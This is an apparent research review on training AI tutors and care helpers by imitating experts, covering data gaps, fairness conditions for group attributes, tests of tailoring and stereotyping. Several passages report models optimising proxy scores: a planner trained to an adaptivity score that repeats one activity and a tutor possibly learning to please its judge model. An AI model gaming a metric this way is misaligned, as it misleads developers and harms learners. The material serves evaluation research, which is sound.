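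A language model has read about far more kinds of people than any set of demonstrations contains. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this helps with tutoring. They scored tutors' replies in 78 real lesson situations on qualities such as choosing a suitable teaching move and not giving away the answer:

| Model | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.629 |
| Same model after imitating teachers | 0.663 |
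| Same model after further training on a judge's scores | 0.832 |
| Best large model without this training | 0.829 |

The large model did almost as well as the specially trained one, so imitation added little. But the developers used very light imitation training, so this result doesn't show how much more thorough training would help. Another language model did the scoring, and the paper doesn't compare results for different kinds of student. Beginners or students with dyslexia could therefore be getting poor help even if the average score is high.

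When a combination of student features has no expert demonstrations, a fluent reply does not show whether it reflects what experts do or only what people have written about such students, including stereotypes.

### Simulated clients

Developers could fill empty cells with simulated people. A language model would play the 63-year-old Polish beginner, and a real teacher or another model would teach her. Twenty simulated students in each of 3,600 cells would take 72,000 sessions, which only a machine could teach at reasonable cost. But if a model plays the teacher too, the sessions only turn assumptions already built into the models into training data, and add no new information about what expert teachers do.

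Using real teachers for a few important cells makes more sense. Their help would be genuine, though they would be responding to a model's idea of a student with dyslexia. If the simulated student makes spelling mistakes but never tires of reading, the teacher won't show how to help a tired student. Human actors have a similar problem. Caines and colleagues say that an earlier dataset, in which paid online workers played teachers and students, is useful for developing chatbots but lacks authenticity.

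*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a paper on training models to write like users, recommends simulation for finding flaws that affect broad populations, and working with experts or the people themselves to learn about the nuances of particular groups. Simulation is therefore least reliable for the rare combinations of features for which developers most want examples.

### Who gains from the profile?

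Since every method of filling gaps can fail for some groups, a developer should check each group separately. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for the fair use of personal features. Let $R_g(h)$ be the error rate for group $g$ under model $h$, let $h_g$ be the personalized model when it is told that a person belongs to $g$, and let $h_0$ be a model without group features. For all groups $g$ and $g'$,

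$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'})$$

The first condition means no group does worse than it would under the general model. The second means no group would do better with the treatment meant for another group. If both hold, people can expect the best results by filling in the form truthfully. If the first fails for a group, its members would do better to leave the form blank, and if the second fails, they would do better to lie about which group they belong to.

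In one test, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. One model also received each person's sex and age group, and added up their effects:

| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
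| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Total error fell by one percentage point, but error rose for men under 30 and women over 60. These groups are small, so the increases amount to only about one more error among the men and three more among the women. The figures are for the training data, though Suriyakumar and colleagues report similar effects on new data.

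The problem was common in other medical data. On four of six datasets, a standard model with separate effects for each feature violated a fair-use condition for at least one group. The test used a lenient 10% significance threshold, so some of these violations may be due to chance. Neither richer models nor a separate model for each group consistently avoided the problem. In one dataset, separate models slightly reduced total error but raised it by 10% for patients over 30 with HIV.

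Another dataset covered 2,066 patients with kidney injury. Adding sex and race to a model that predicted deaths improved it overall but made it significantly worse for two groups of men. The error rate for men in the "other" race category would have been 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported a different race.

The simplest remedy is to give the harmed groups the general model. This can only help them, provided the developer has identified them correctly.

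### Why nobody can check every group

Identifying the harmed groups takes a lot of data. Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, show that with 19 or more yes/no attributes, even a dataset of 8 billion people is too small to verify reliably that every group gains at least one percentage point of accuracy. Nineteen attributes make 524,288 groups, which would still average about 15,000 people each. With 50,000 people, a more typical number in medicine, they put the limit at three attributes.

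Accuracy measured on $m$ people has a random error of roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, so detecting a difference of 0.01 takes around 10,000 people in each group. With more groups, it is also more likely that at least one harmed group will appear to have gained by chance.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a tighter bound. For $d$ groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is at least

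$$m \ge \frac{\ln\left(1 + 4d(1-2v)^2\right)}{\ln(1+\epsilon^2)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest gain in accuracy that matters and $v$ is the highest acceptable error rate for the test, averaging false alarms and missed gains. With $v = 25\%$, which is halfway between perfection and a coin toss, the formula gives:

| Number of groups | Gain to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
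| 4 | 1 point | 16,100 | 64,000 |
| 3,600 | 1 point | 82,000 | 295 million |
| 4 | 10 points | 162 | 650 |
| 3,600 | 10 points | 823 | 3 million |

The tutor's developer has 2.8 people per cell. These numbers are also minimums, so a test with that many people could still be unreliable.

However, the bound covers the worst case, in which the two models may disagree about almost everyone. If they disagree about only 10% of people, the required number falls roughly tenfold. Developers may also know enough about their data to rule out the worst case. The result therefore means only that a developer with a detailed profile usually can't promise that every group benefits, not that personalization harms anyone.

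Even two attributes can leave too few examples to test whether using them helps. Cornelis and colleagues tested whether age and race helped to predict which hospital patients would stay more than three days. Among 13,337 patients, the model with these attributes made slightly fewer errors overall, but its error rate was 2.2 percentage points higher for non-white patients aged 18 to 45. Any test for the 0.2-point gain they were looking for would be wrong at least 40% of the time. The data were sufficient to test for a gain when the model instead predicted the length of stay, because the size of an error in days carries more information than whether a prediction was right or wrong.

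### When the score is agreement with experts

A clone's score, the probability it gives to the expert's action, is also a matter of degree, which makes testing easier. For scores with a bell-shaped distribution, Cornelis and colleagues replace the division by $\ln(1+\epsilon^2)$ with multiplication by $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gain from person to person. If the profile improves prediction by an average of 0.05 bits per decision and $\sigma$ is 0.2 bits, the minimum is about 26 students per group for four groups and 130 per group for 3,600 groups. Testing all 3,600 groups would still take about 470,000 students, but a developer could easily test a few broad groups.

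The fair-use conditions mean less with this score, though, than they do for a medical diagnosis, where a lower error rate is clearly better for the patient. A clone meets the first condition if the profile-conditioned policy predicts what experts did with a group at least as well as the general policy does. If teachers give one group worse help, the clone passes by giving that group worse help too, and a general policy that treated the group better would count as less accurate.

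With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a clone would always pass both conditions, because it would match the experts separately in every cell. A failure is therefore a sign of too little data or too rigid a model, and isn't evidence about whether the experts were right. To learn whether a group would be better off with another group's help, a developer has to measure results or ask the people concerned.

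Scoring by agreement also penalizes good replies that differ from the recorded one. Yang and colleagues treat the teacher's reply as an anchor, not as the only right answer. A student who can benefit from either a hint or a correction loses nothing if the tutor picks the one her teacher didn't. The robotics researchers found that a clone's match to held-out demonstrations often did not predict how well it did the task.

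Part of a gain in agreement may not depend on whose profile the model receives. *Less Is Personal* (2026) tested this with models that write text for particular users. A user's own profile raised the log-probability of their real text by 0.041 per word piece. A different user's profile with similar content raised it by 0.024, more than half as much. A developer who compares a clone only with the general policy could mistake this generic benefit for tailoring. Checking the second fair-use condition helps prevent this mistake because it involves swapping profiles.

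### When to fall back and when to ask

A tutor needs a rule for students in thinly covered cells. One possible rule, which follows from the methods above, has three steps:

1. Start with the student's full cell and drop fields, beginning with those that matter least to the help, until the group contains at least $r$ different people. Partial pooling then gives the group's own data a weight of at least one half.
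2. Use the policy for that group if it predicts experts' help for held-out members of the group at least as well as the general policy does. Otherwise, or if there are too few members to tell, use the general policy by blanking the profile.
3. If the two policies would give clearly different help and a mistake would matter, ask the student before choosing.

For the 63-year-old Polish beginner with dyslexia who is preparing for an interview, the full cell is probably empty. By the percentages at the start of this section, dropping her first language leaves one of the 10,000 students, and also dropping her age leaves 10, which is still too few with $r = 20$. Dropping the goal as well leaves 100 beginners with dyslexia, whose data would get a weight of 0.83. Leaving the goal out of this calculation does little harm, because the tutor can ask her about the interview and choose suitable exercises.

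The rule should count only people whom experts helped, since a thousand simulated students would make a combination of features with no real examples look well covered. It should also never drop a field that affects safety, such as an allergy. If too few people share such a feature, a human expert should decide.

Asking the user can be more informative than a detailed profile. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* calls the worry about scarce personal data "valid but overstated", partly because some methods need only a few examples from each user. *P-GenRM* (2026) supports this with a model that predicts which replies a user will prefer. The model was right 60% of the time after seeing one of the user's earlier choices, 65% after two and 73% after three. A fourth made no difference. Adding information from groups of similar users improved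 accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Since students don't always prefer the help that teaches them most, a tutor should ask mainly about facts and needs that an expert would want to know. It could ask the woman with dyslexia whether long written explanations tire her. If they do, it can keep its explanations short or read them aloud, even if no teacher in the demonstrations had a student like her.

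## Whether trained models tailor help as experts do

A test of tailoring has to check whether a tutor's help changes with the student, and whether experts would change theirs in the same way. A trained tutor can give good replies on average without adjusting them to the student, or it can adjust them in ways that no teacher would. Most experiments on trained tutors measure something easier, such as the quality of single replies.

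### An English tutor trained on real lessons

The tutor that Yang and colleagues trained is a profile-conditioned policy with a very short profile. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and trained it on a collection of real lessons. For each teacher's turn, the model received the conversation so far, the student's overall level and the task's level, and learned to predict what the teacher wrote next.

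Yang and colleagues added a second training stage after imitation because real teachers often write "OK thanks" or change the subject, and a model that copies their words may learn the brevity and small talk but not the teaching decisions. In this stage, the model wrote eight replies to each situation, and another language model scored them. The scoring model was given the teacher's real reply and which of 13 teaching moves it made, such as giving a hint, correcting directly or asking the student to try again. The reward still favored the teacher's choice of move, though not her exact words, and replies lost points for giving away answers or going off topic.

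The parts of the tutor's test score are more informative than the overall rise from 0.629 to 0.832 that the two stages produced:

| Quality of the reply | Before training | After training | Best score of any larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable teaching move | 0.516 | 0.692 | 0.756 |
| Leaves the work to the student | 0.516 | 0.801 | 0.750 |
| Accurate about English | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.974 |
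| Natural, supportive tone | 0.756 | 0.872 | 0.939 |
| Short and focused | 0.561 | 0.878 | 0.808 |

The trained tutor ranked first at leaving the work to the student and at staying focused. A tutor can improve at both without considering who the student is, by keeping its replies short and withholding the answer from everyone. Choosing a teaching move is closer to tailoring, and five larger models that lacked this training did better at it. On LongTutor, a separate test of personalized tutoring over long histories, the small model's score for teaching quality rose only from 3.71 to 3.83.

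The same judge model supplied the rewards in training and the scores in the test, so the tutor may partly have learned to produce whatever this judge scores highly. Ratings by people provide a check. Fifty learners each had four short conversations with different tutors, without knowing which was which, and rated each tutor from 1 to 7. The trained tutor averaged 5.54, compared with 5.15 for the same model before training and 5.47 and 5.45 for two much larger models. The differences between the trained tutor and the larger models are too small to show which of the three is best. Training improved ratings for encouragement the most, but the trained tutor scored below both larger models on helping learners correct themselves. The learners rated how helpful each tutor seemed, and nobody tested what they had learned.

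Even the small gain from imitation alone may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the imitation-trained model's score (0.602 to 0.724) includes the untrained model's score. The imitation stage used only about 150 of the 2,702 training examples.

Yang and colleagues report no test in which they removed or changed the student's level in the profile, so the profile's effect is unmeasured. The tutor may use the recorded level, judge the level from the student's writing, or teach everyone in much the same way.

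### Habits that suit every student

In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) trained models on far more data. Polygence, a company that Perczel and Chow run, pairs students with highly educated tutors for projects that typically last four to six months, and has recorded more than 100,000 hours of tutoring. The researchers used a language model to remove the tutors' personal stories and interjections such as "yeah" from the transcripts, then fine-tuned two commercial models to imitate the tutors.

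They first compared human tutors with models that had no such training:

| Habit | Human tutors | Most untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | About 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per turn that contains any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before wrapping up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Known facts about the student uncovered | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
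| Checks coding skill before a coding project | Almost always | 50–80% |

Fine-tuning moved the models towards the human figures on all six habits. Students' share of the conversation doubled, and conversations had 50% more turns. The first four habits changed quickly. Finding out about the student and checking coding skill took much more training, and the models still uncovered far less than 100% of the known facts about the student. A target of 100% is too strict, because it counts only the facts that came up in the original lesson, and even an excellent tutor would uncover a somewhat different set.

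The two slow habits matter most for tailoring, because a tutor can't adjust to a student it knows nothing about. Shorter turns and fewer questions suit nearly everyone, so a general policy can learn them.

Matching an average doesn't show tailoring either. Suppose human tutors use 40 words per turn with beginners and 104 with advanced students, and teach equal numbers of each. Their average is 72 words, so a model that uses 72 words with everyone matches it, although its turns are too long for beginners and too short for advanced students. Perczel and colleagues would have to compare the model with human tutors separately for each kind of student to detect this.

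The students were also simulated, by a model fine-tuned on the students' side of the recordings. It played ten real students in about ten conversations each. An ordinary model playing a student wrote much longer turns than people do, and fine-tuning brought its habits closer to theirs. But a simulation that matches people's general habits can still misrepresent individual students.

Kirk and colleagues measured this difference by having GPT-4o play each participant from a profile. Across all trials, its rankings of four chatbots were very close to people's, but it was much worse at picking a particular participant's favorite. It was right 40% of the time when it read that person's real conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 69% of the time. Simulated students may therefore be good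 enough to compare tutors overall, but they are a weak test of whether help suits the person receiving it.

### Taking information away

A more direct test is to remove a fact about the learner and see whether the help changes. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, did this with 75 moments from algebra practice, in which ten children solved equations with help from a computer tutor and a parent. Three language models suggested what the parent could say next. The full prompt included the child's correct steps and mistakes, the next step, the skills involved and any hints the child had seen. Borchers and Shou removed one of these at a time and collected 1,350 replies in all.

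Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing item made a significant difference. Llama3-70B changed its suggestions when the prompt left out the child's mistakes. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama3-8B did not change theirs significantly, whichever item was missing.

This is weaker evidence that the models ignored the learner than it appears, because the test could detect only large changes. Borchers and Shou converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distance between the replies with and without an item. They compared this with the distance between replies after shuffling them together. Most shuffled pairs came from different moments, often with different equations, so they had less in common. To count as significant, removing an item had to change the reply more than switching to another moment typically would. The test could easily miss a change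 from a hint to a direct correction of the same mistake.

Removing an item from the prompt may also remove little information. If the prompt still shows that the next step is to divide both sides by 2, the model can infer that the skill is division. All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, gave newer models a related but simpler task. Each prompt listed between four and seven mathematics tasks and stated which of them a learner had mastered. The model had to name every task the learner was now ready for, meaning each unmastered task whose prerequisites she had all mastered. Six models answered for every possible state of knowledge in four small topics:

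| What the prompt provided | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tasks | 61.3% |
| Descriptions, with a request to work out the prerequisites first | 62.8% |
| The prerequisites | 96.3% |
| Every possible state of knowledge | 98.2% |

The right answer depends on what the learner has mastered, so the models must have used that information to score 96.3%. Most of their earlier mistakes therefore came from not knowing how the parts of the curriculum were related. Current models can evidently adjust to a learner's record when they know what each fact in it implies.

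Steiner and Hochweber point out that a simple program can do this particular task without a language model. They also compared the answers with a fixed curriculum, not with teachers' choices. Still, the result suggests that demonstrations need to teach what can't be written down like a list of prerequisites, such as how much to help an anxious student. A clone has to learn this from cases where teachers helped students with different levels of anxiety.

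Without such cases, adding a profile can make help worse. In *PRISM-X*, one of the four chatbots was an ordinary model whose prompt described the participant. Some descriptions contained only demographic facts, while others also summarized the person's stated preferences and past conversations. Participants chose this chatbot's first reply in 17.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the ordinary model without a description. After full conversations, they rated it 3.6 points lower on a 100-point scale.

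Part of the reason was that the chatbot with a description wrote the shortest replies, and people tended to prefer longer ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, it was no longer significantly less likely to be people's first choice. Richer descriptions earned an average rating of 59, compared with 52 for demographic facts alone and 65 for the model trained on participants' own ratings. These were small models, and participants judged what they liked, so a profile might still improve a tutor's teaching. But the result gives reason not to assume that a model will use a profile well.

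### When the target is a score for adaptivity

If models adapt poorly, a developer might define a score for adaptivity and train them on it. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tried this. They gave a model a short description of an invented learner and asked for a plan of five activities. For each activity, the model had to choose one of four options for each of five features, including content difficulty, task type and amount of support. Tables based on learning theories gave every option a value from −1 to 1 for each kind of learner, and the plan's score was the average value of the chosen options.

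Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.29 across 2,000 learners. Choosing at random would have averaged about 0.18, so by this measure the model adapted its plans only slightly. The researchers then found the highest-scoring plan for each of 589 learners and trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to copy those plans. This was ordinary cloning, except that the plans came from a scoring table instead of an expert.

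Thirty-one people with education degrees rated plans before and after the change, without knowing which plans were different:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity score, 30 lowest-scoring plans | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Educators' rating of those plans, out of 5 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| Educators' rating of 8 plans left unchanged | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The reason lies in how the score adds up. If $f(a_t, u)$ is the value of option $a_t$ in activity $t$ for learner $u$, the score for one of the five matters is

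$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5} f(a_t, u)$$

The learner $u$ stays the same across all five activities, as if she learned nothing from the first four. The best option for the first activity is therefore the best for all of them, and the highest-scoring plan repeats it five times. The trained model produced this kind of plan for every learner, including 200 who were not in the training data. Educators noticed the repetition, and those who complained about it gave especially low ratings.

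After training, the model also gave all 200 new learners the same type of task, repeated practice, whatever they already knew. Before training, it had used all four types. Its score for choosing the task type fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four scores raised the total from 0.30 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the model had become more adaptive.

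The right type of task depended partly on the learner's stage, from first introduction to full mastery. Neither model could reliably identify the stage from the descriptions, nor could a simple program trained to do so. This probably explains why the model stopped tailoring the type of task in particular.

Repetition may not explain the whole fall in ratings. The training plans took their justifications from a bank of 100 stock phrases, and the model copied these almost word for word, so its explanations no longer mentioned the learner. The educators never rated plans from Qwen3-32B before its training, only from Gemini, but the two models had nearly identical scores and variety at that point, so the switch of model is unlikely to have caused the fall.

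Letting the imagined learner progress during the plan cut the trained model's advantage from 0.37 to 0.07, but the score still favored the trained model even though educators clearly preferred the original plans. Teachers' real lesson sequences don't have this problem, because they already contain the variety. A developer who trains a model to imitate them could still be misled by using such a score to choose between versions of that model.

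### What AI judges miss

Using a language model as the judge avoids fixed tables, but AI judges can apply a simplistic standard of personalization. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that writes research reports for scientists. The tool infers a profile from papers the scientist selects, suggests ways to adapt the report, and then writes it. AI judges who were shown a profile chose personalized suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time, but five scientists in an early trial liked the two kinds about equally.

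Depending on the model, 16–28% of personalized suggestions also conflicted with the question, compared with 7–11% of generic ones. A scientist who asks about an unfamiliar field may not want an answer that keeps returning to her own field.

In longer interviews, 21 users found 73% of the tool's profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory. They also identified nine kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated what the user knew. When Balepur and colleagues asked AI judges to predict which outputs users had found satisfactory, the judges never did better than always giving the most common answer. An English tutor that overestimates a student could fail in the same way, by giving replies that seem to fit her profile but that she can't follow.

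Researchers seldom study personalized systems with their intended users. Balepur and colleagues found 31 papers on personalization at a major 2025 conference on language technology, and only two had run such studies.

Tutoring research has a similar gap. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined 88 studies of conversational tutors built on language models:

| What the study included | Number of studies |
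|---|---|
| Some evaluation of teaching quality | 77 |
| An explicit teaching policy | 62 |
| A result for the learner or the task | 34 |
| An explicit estimate of the learner's state | 20 |
| Help that depended on this estimate | 14 |
| All of the last four | 9 |
| A direct measure of what people learned | 10 |
| Evidence that learning lasted or transferred to new material | 1 |

Many of these studies had other aims, so the low numbers don't mean that they failed. But even the nine studies with all four elements did not necessarily show that a different learner would have received different help. Adak and colleagues stress that having a component is weaker evidence than showing that it works.

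Few studies measured learning, but some of their results are encouraging. In a five-month trial in high schools, students whose tutor adjusted the difficulty of practice to each of them did better on the final exam, which they took without help, than students who practiced in a fixed sequence. The tutor learned to choose exercises through reinforcement learning, so the trial supports adapting practice to students but not learning to adapt it by copying teachers.

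### Changing one field

The simplest test of whether a clone tailors help as experts do is to change one profile field and compare its response with the experts' response. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend testing tutors on pairs of cases that differ in one fact about the learner, and Adak and colleagues also want evidence that a different learner state leads to different help. For a clone, the developer also needs to know how experts' help would change, because a large change in the clone's replies is a fault if teachers would have given both students the same help.

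For the English tutor, a developer could stop a recorded lesson just before the teacher replies and make two copies, one with "advanced" in the student's profile and the other with "beginner". Each teacher sees one copy, chosen at random, and writes the next reply. The model replies to both copies many times. People who don't know whether a teacher or the model wrote each reply, or which profile it was written for, then sort all the replies by teaching move.

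Let $\Delta_E(a)$ be the change in how often experts choose move $a$ when the profile changes from $u$ to $u'$, and let $\Delta_M(a)$ be the same for the model:

$$\Delta_E(a) = \pi_E(a \mid s,u') - \pi_E(a \mid s,u), \qquad \Delta_M(a) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s,u') - \pi_\theta(a \mid s,u)$$

One way to compare them is to measure how far the model moves in the experts' direction, as a fraction of the distance they move:

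$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_a \Delta_M(a)\,\Delta_E(a)}{\sum_a \Delta_E(a)^2}$$

Suppose the replies to "Yesterday I have seen a good film" were as follows:

| | Hint | Correct | Move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, advanced student | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Teachers, beginner | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Change in teachers' choices | −40 | +40 | 0 |
| Model, advanced student | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Model, beginner | 40% | 40% | 20% |
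| Change in model's choices | −10 | 0 | +10 |

Then $\lambda = 0.04/0.32 = 0.125$, so the model moves only an eighth as far as the teachers do. It also ignores the mistake more often when the student is a beginner, which the teachers don't do. A judge scoring the replies one at a time might miss both problems, since every reply is something a teacher might write.

A clone that tailors help as the experts do has a $\lambda$ near 1 and makes few other changes. A value well above 1 means the clone exaggerates the difference, which strong guidance can cause, and a negative value means it tailors in the wrong direction. If the experts don't respond to the field at all, $\lambda$ is undefined, and the developer should check that the clone doesn't respond either.

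Models also change their answers for irrelevant reasons. When Steiner and Hochweber changed only the order of the tasks in a prompt, about 15% of the models' answers changed. The developer should therefore run each copy several times and check whether answers differ more between copies than between repeats of the same copy. This would also have made Borchers and Shou's test much more sensitive.

Teachers are the main expense. With 20 teachers per copy, a 40-point change in how often they hint would be distinguishable from chance, but a 10-point change would not. Detecting a 10-point change reliably takes roughly 400 replies per copy. Forty teachers could provide enough replies for both copies if each replied in 20 different lessons, although the developer would need somewhat more because replies from the same teacher tend to be similar. This would measure the average change across the lessons,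 but measuring the change in a particular lesson would take many more teachers.

Sorting replies into teaching moves adds some error. In Yang and colleagues' project, two trained annotators agreed on the moves 76% of the time. The comparison is easier for systems that choose a move before writing the reply. Adak and colleagues mention two such systems. Bridge chooses how to correct a student based on the student's mistake, and BIPED uses a set of moves drawn from human English tutors.

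A goal, such as an interview in June, is a better profile field to test than a recorded level, because a student's writing in a grammar exercise can contradict her level but not her goal. The developer should also include pairs in which the profile stays the same and the student's last few messages change, since human tutors respond mainly to those messages.

The same test could work for therapy and care, which none of these experiments covered. Therapists could reply to written cases that differ in one fact about the client. Carers would need to watch films, because they respond to things that writing leaves out. An actor could play the same morning twice, once tired and once rested, with everything else as similar as possible. If the carers' choices differ but the clone's don't, the developer can add "tired" to the clone's input and run the test again. If the clone still treats both versions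 alike, it hasn't learned how the carers use that information.

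## When tailoring becomes stereotyping

A clone can get a perfect score on that last test and still treat people unfairly, because it scores best by copying the experts' biases too.

A cloned helper can stereotype people because its experts did. It can also do so when a person's profile contains little besides her group, so it gives her whatever suits the group's average member. Or it may have learned stereotypes from its pretraining text that the demonstrations didn't correct. These causes need different remedies. For example, removing biased experts' demonstrations from the data doesn't remove stereotypes learned in pretraining.

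### Bias in the demonstrations

Some of the best evidence of bias among experts comes from pain treatment, because patients can rate their own pain. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024) examined the records of 21,851 emergency patients in two countries. Both male and female doctors prescribed pain relief to women less often than to men, even after the researchers adjusted for reported pain and many other facts about the patient, doctor and department. The records may omit a medical reason for the difference, but an experiment with written cases also points to bias, since 109 nurses judged women's pain to be less intense than men's. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*, which covers 106,888 helicopter rescue missions, also found that women got fewer and weaker painkillers despite similar pain assessments. The gap seemed to come from decisions about whether to start or step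 up treatment.

In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) looked for a cause of racial differences in pain care. They gave 222 White American medical students and residents two written cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient. About half thought that at least one false claim about biological differences, such as that Black people have thicker skin, was possibly true. Those who held more of these beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's on a scale from 0 to 10, and recommended the right treatment 15 percentage points less often for the Black patient. Those who held fewer rated the Black patient's pain higher than the White patient's and showed no significant bias in treatment.

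In this sample the two tendencies largely canceled out, so race made no significant difference on average. A clone trained on everyone's answers would probably have shown little bias, while one trained mainly on participants with many false beliefs would have learned to undertreat Black patients. Pooling doctors' answers doesn't help when most of them have the same bias, as the emergency doctors did with women.

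*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) summarizes research that found that teachers, especially White teachers, give minority students more praise and less substantive criticism, partly for fear of appearing racist. An AI tutor that copies this bias will seem supportive while teaching those students less.

Experts can also neglect people, which is harder to see in a dataset. Baker, Dee and colleagues (2018), in *Bias in Online Classes*, posted 992 comments in the forums of 124 online courses under randomly assigned names that suggested a race and sex. Instructors answered about 12% of the comments under White male names and 6% of the others. This evidence is only suggestive, because a test for any difference among all eight groups was not significant. A tutor trained only on comments that received an answer won't learn to ignore anyone, but it will have fewer examples of how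 to help the students whom instructors ignored.

Such biases barely show in the clone's average loss. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an emergency study in which 67% of men and 60% of women received pain relief, although their pain scores were similar. With equal numbers of men and women, knowing a patient's sex would lower a clone's loss by only 0.004 bits per decision. A developer could therefore leave sex out of the profile with almost no drop in accuracy, but the bias might remain because a model can often infer a patient's sex from the rest of the record.

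### Replacing people with their group's average

Even when the experts are unbiased, a model that has only a person's profile can at best predict what is typical of people like her.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this. They asked seven language models to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and compared the answers with those of 1,000 respondents. The models received either no information about the respondent; a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status; or a conversation about careers or investments in which another model played the respondent. The researchers measured accuracy as the average correlation between a model's answers and the person's own.

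Zhong and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models were describing the person or the group. For each group, such as people with the same level of education, they found the median human answer to every question and called this the group's center. The homogenization rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers lie closer to that center than the person's own answers do:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\lVert m_u - c_g \rVert < \lVert h_u - c_g \rVert\,\big]$$

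Here $U$ is the set of people, $m_u$ contains the model's answers for person $u$, $h_u$ contains her own answers, and $c_g$ is her group's center. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The human baseline is about 50%, which is the rate when another member of the group, chosen at random, replaces the model.

| Model | Accuracy: no profile | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: dialogue | Homogenization: profile | Homogenization: dialogue |
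|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. For all six profile features, those five models also pulled people toward the center of their own group more often than chance would explain. Zhong and colleagues tested for chance by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model homogenized people more.

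They conclude that the models gained accuracy by stereotyping, but much of this is unavoidable when a profile is all the model has. Suppose people's answers to a question vary around their group's average with variance $\sigma^2$. Predicting the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$, while answering like a randomly chosen member of the group gives $2\sigma^2$. Predicting the average is more accurate, but its homogenization rate is near 100%, compared with about 50% for the random answers. A high rate is therefore a fault mainly when the model had evidence about the individual and didn't use it. It can also be a fault when accuracy doesn't improve, as with Qwen2.5-7B, which moved its answers toward the center for 69% of people while becoming less accurate.

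Dialogue lowered the homogenization rate for every model, and brought it below the human baseline for five of them. But the answers did not generally come closer to the person's own. All five models that had gained from a profile were less accurate with dialogue than with the profile. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, whose homogenization fell most, did worse with dialogue than with no information. This isn't surprising, because the model that played the respondent worked from the same profile and could reveal little else about the person.

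The researchers also used 80 conversations with real people, and three of the four models moved significantly further from the group's center than they did with a profile. This doesn't show that they moved toward the individual. Storing more about the user can also increase homogenization, as it did when GPT-5.1 received a "memory" of values alongside the profile and its homogenization rate rose from 81% to 93%.

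These were prompted models answering a survey, not clones helping people. A clone that samples its replies should keep the variety within a group, but like the clone in the care home, it may get the group's overall mix of help right while giving individuals help that doesn't suit them.

### Stereotypes from pretraining

Tan and colleagues show what a language model does with a label when it has no demonstrations to follow. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on 600 real student essays. The prompts differed only in a sentence about the student, such as "The student is female." They then looked for words that became more or less common:

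| Label | Feedback had more | Feedback had less |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | Spelling, grammar and vocabulary | Evidence and argument |
| Learning disability | Praise, and advice to write shorter, simpler sentences | Reasoning and analysis |
| Black | Praise, personal experience and social issues | Corrections, evidence and claims |
| Hispanic | Formal English, family and culture | Evidence and argument |
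| Female | Personal warmth and empathy | Explanation, data and detail |

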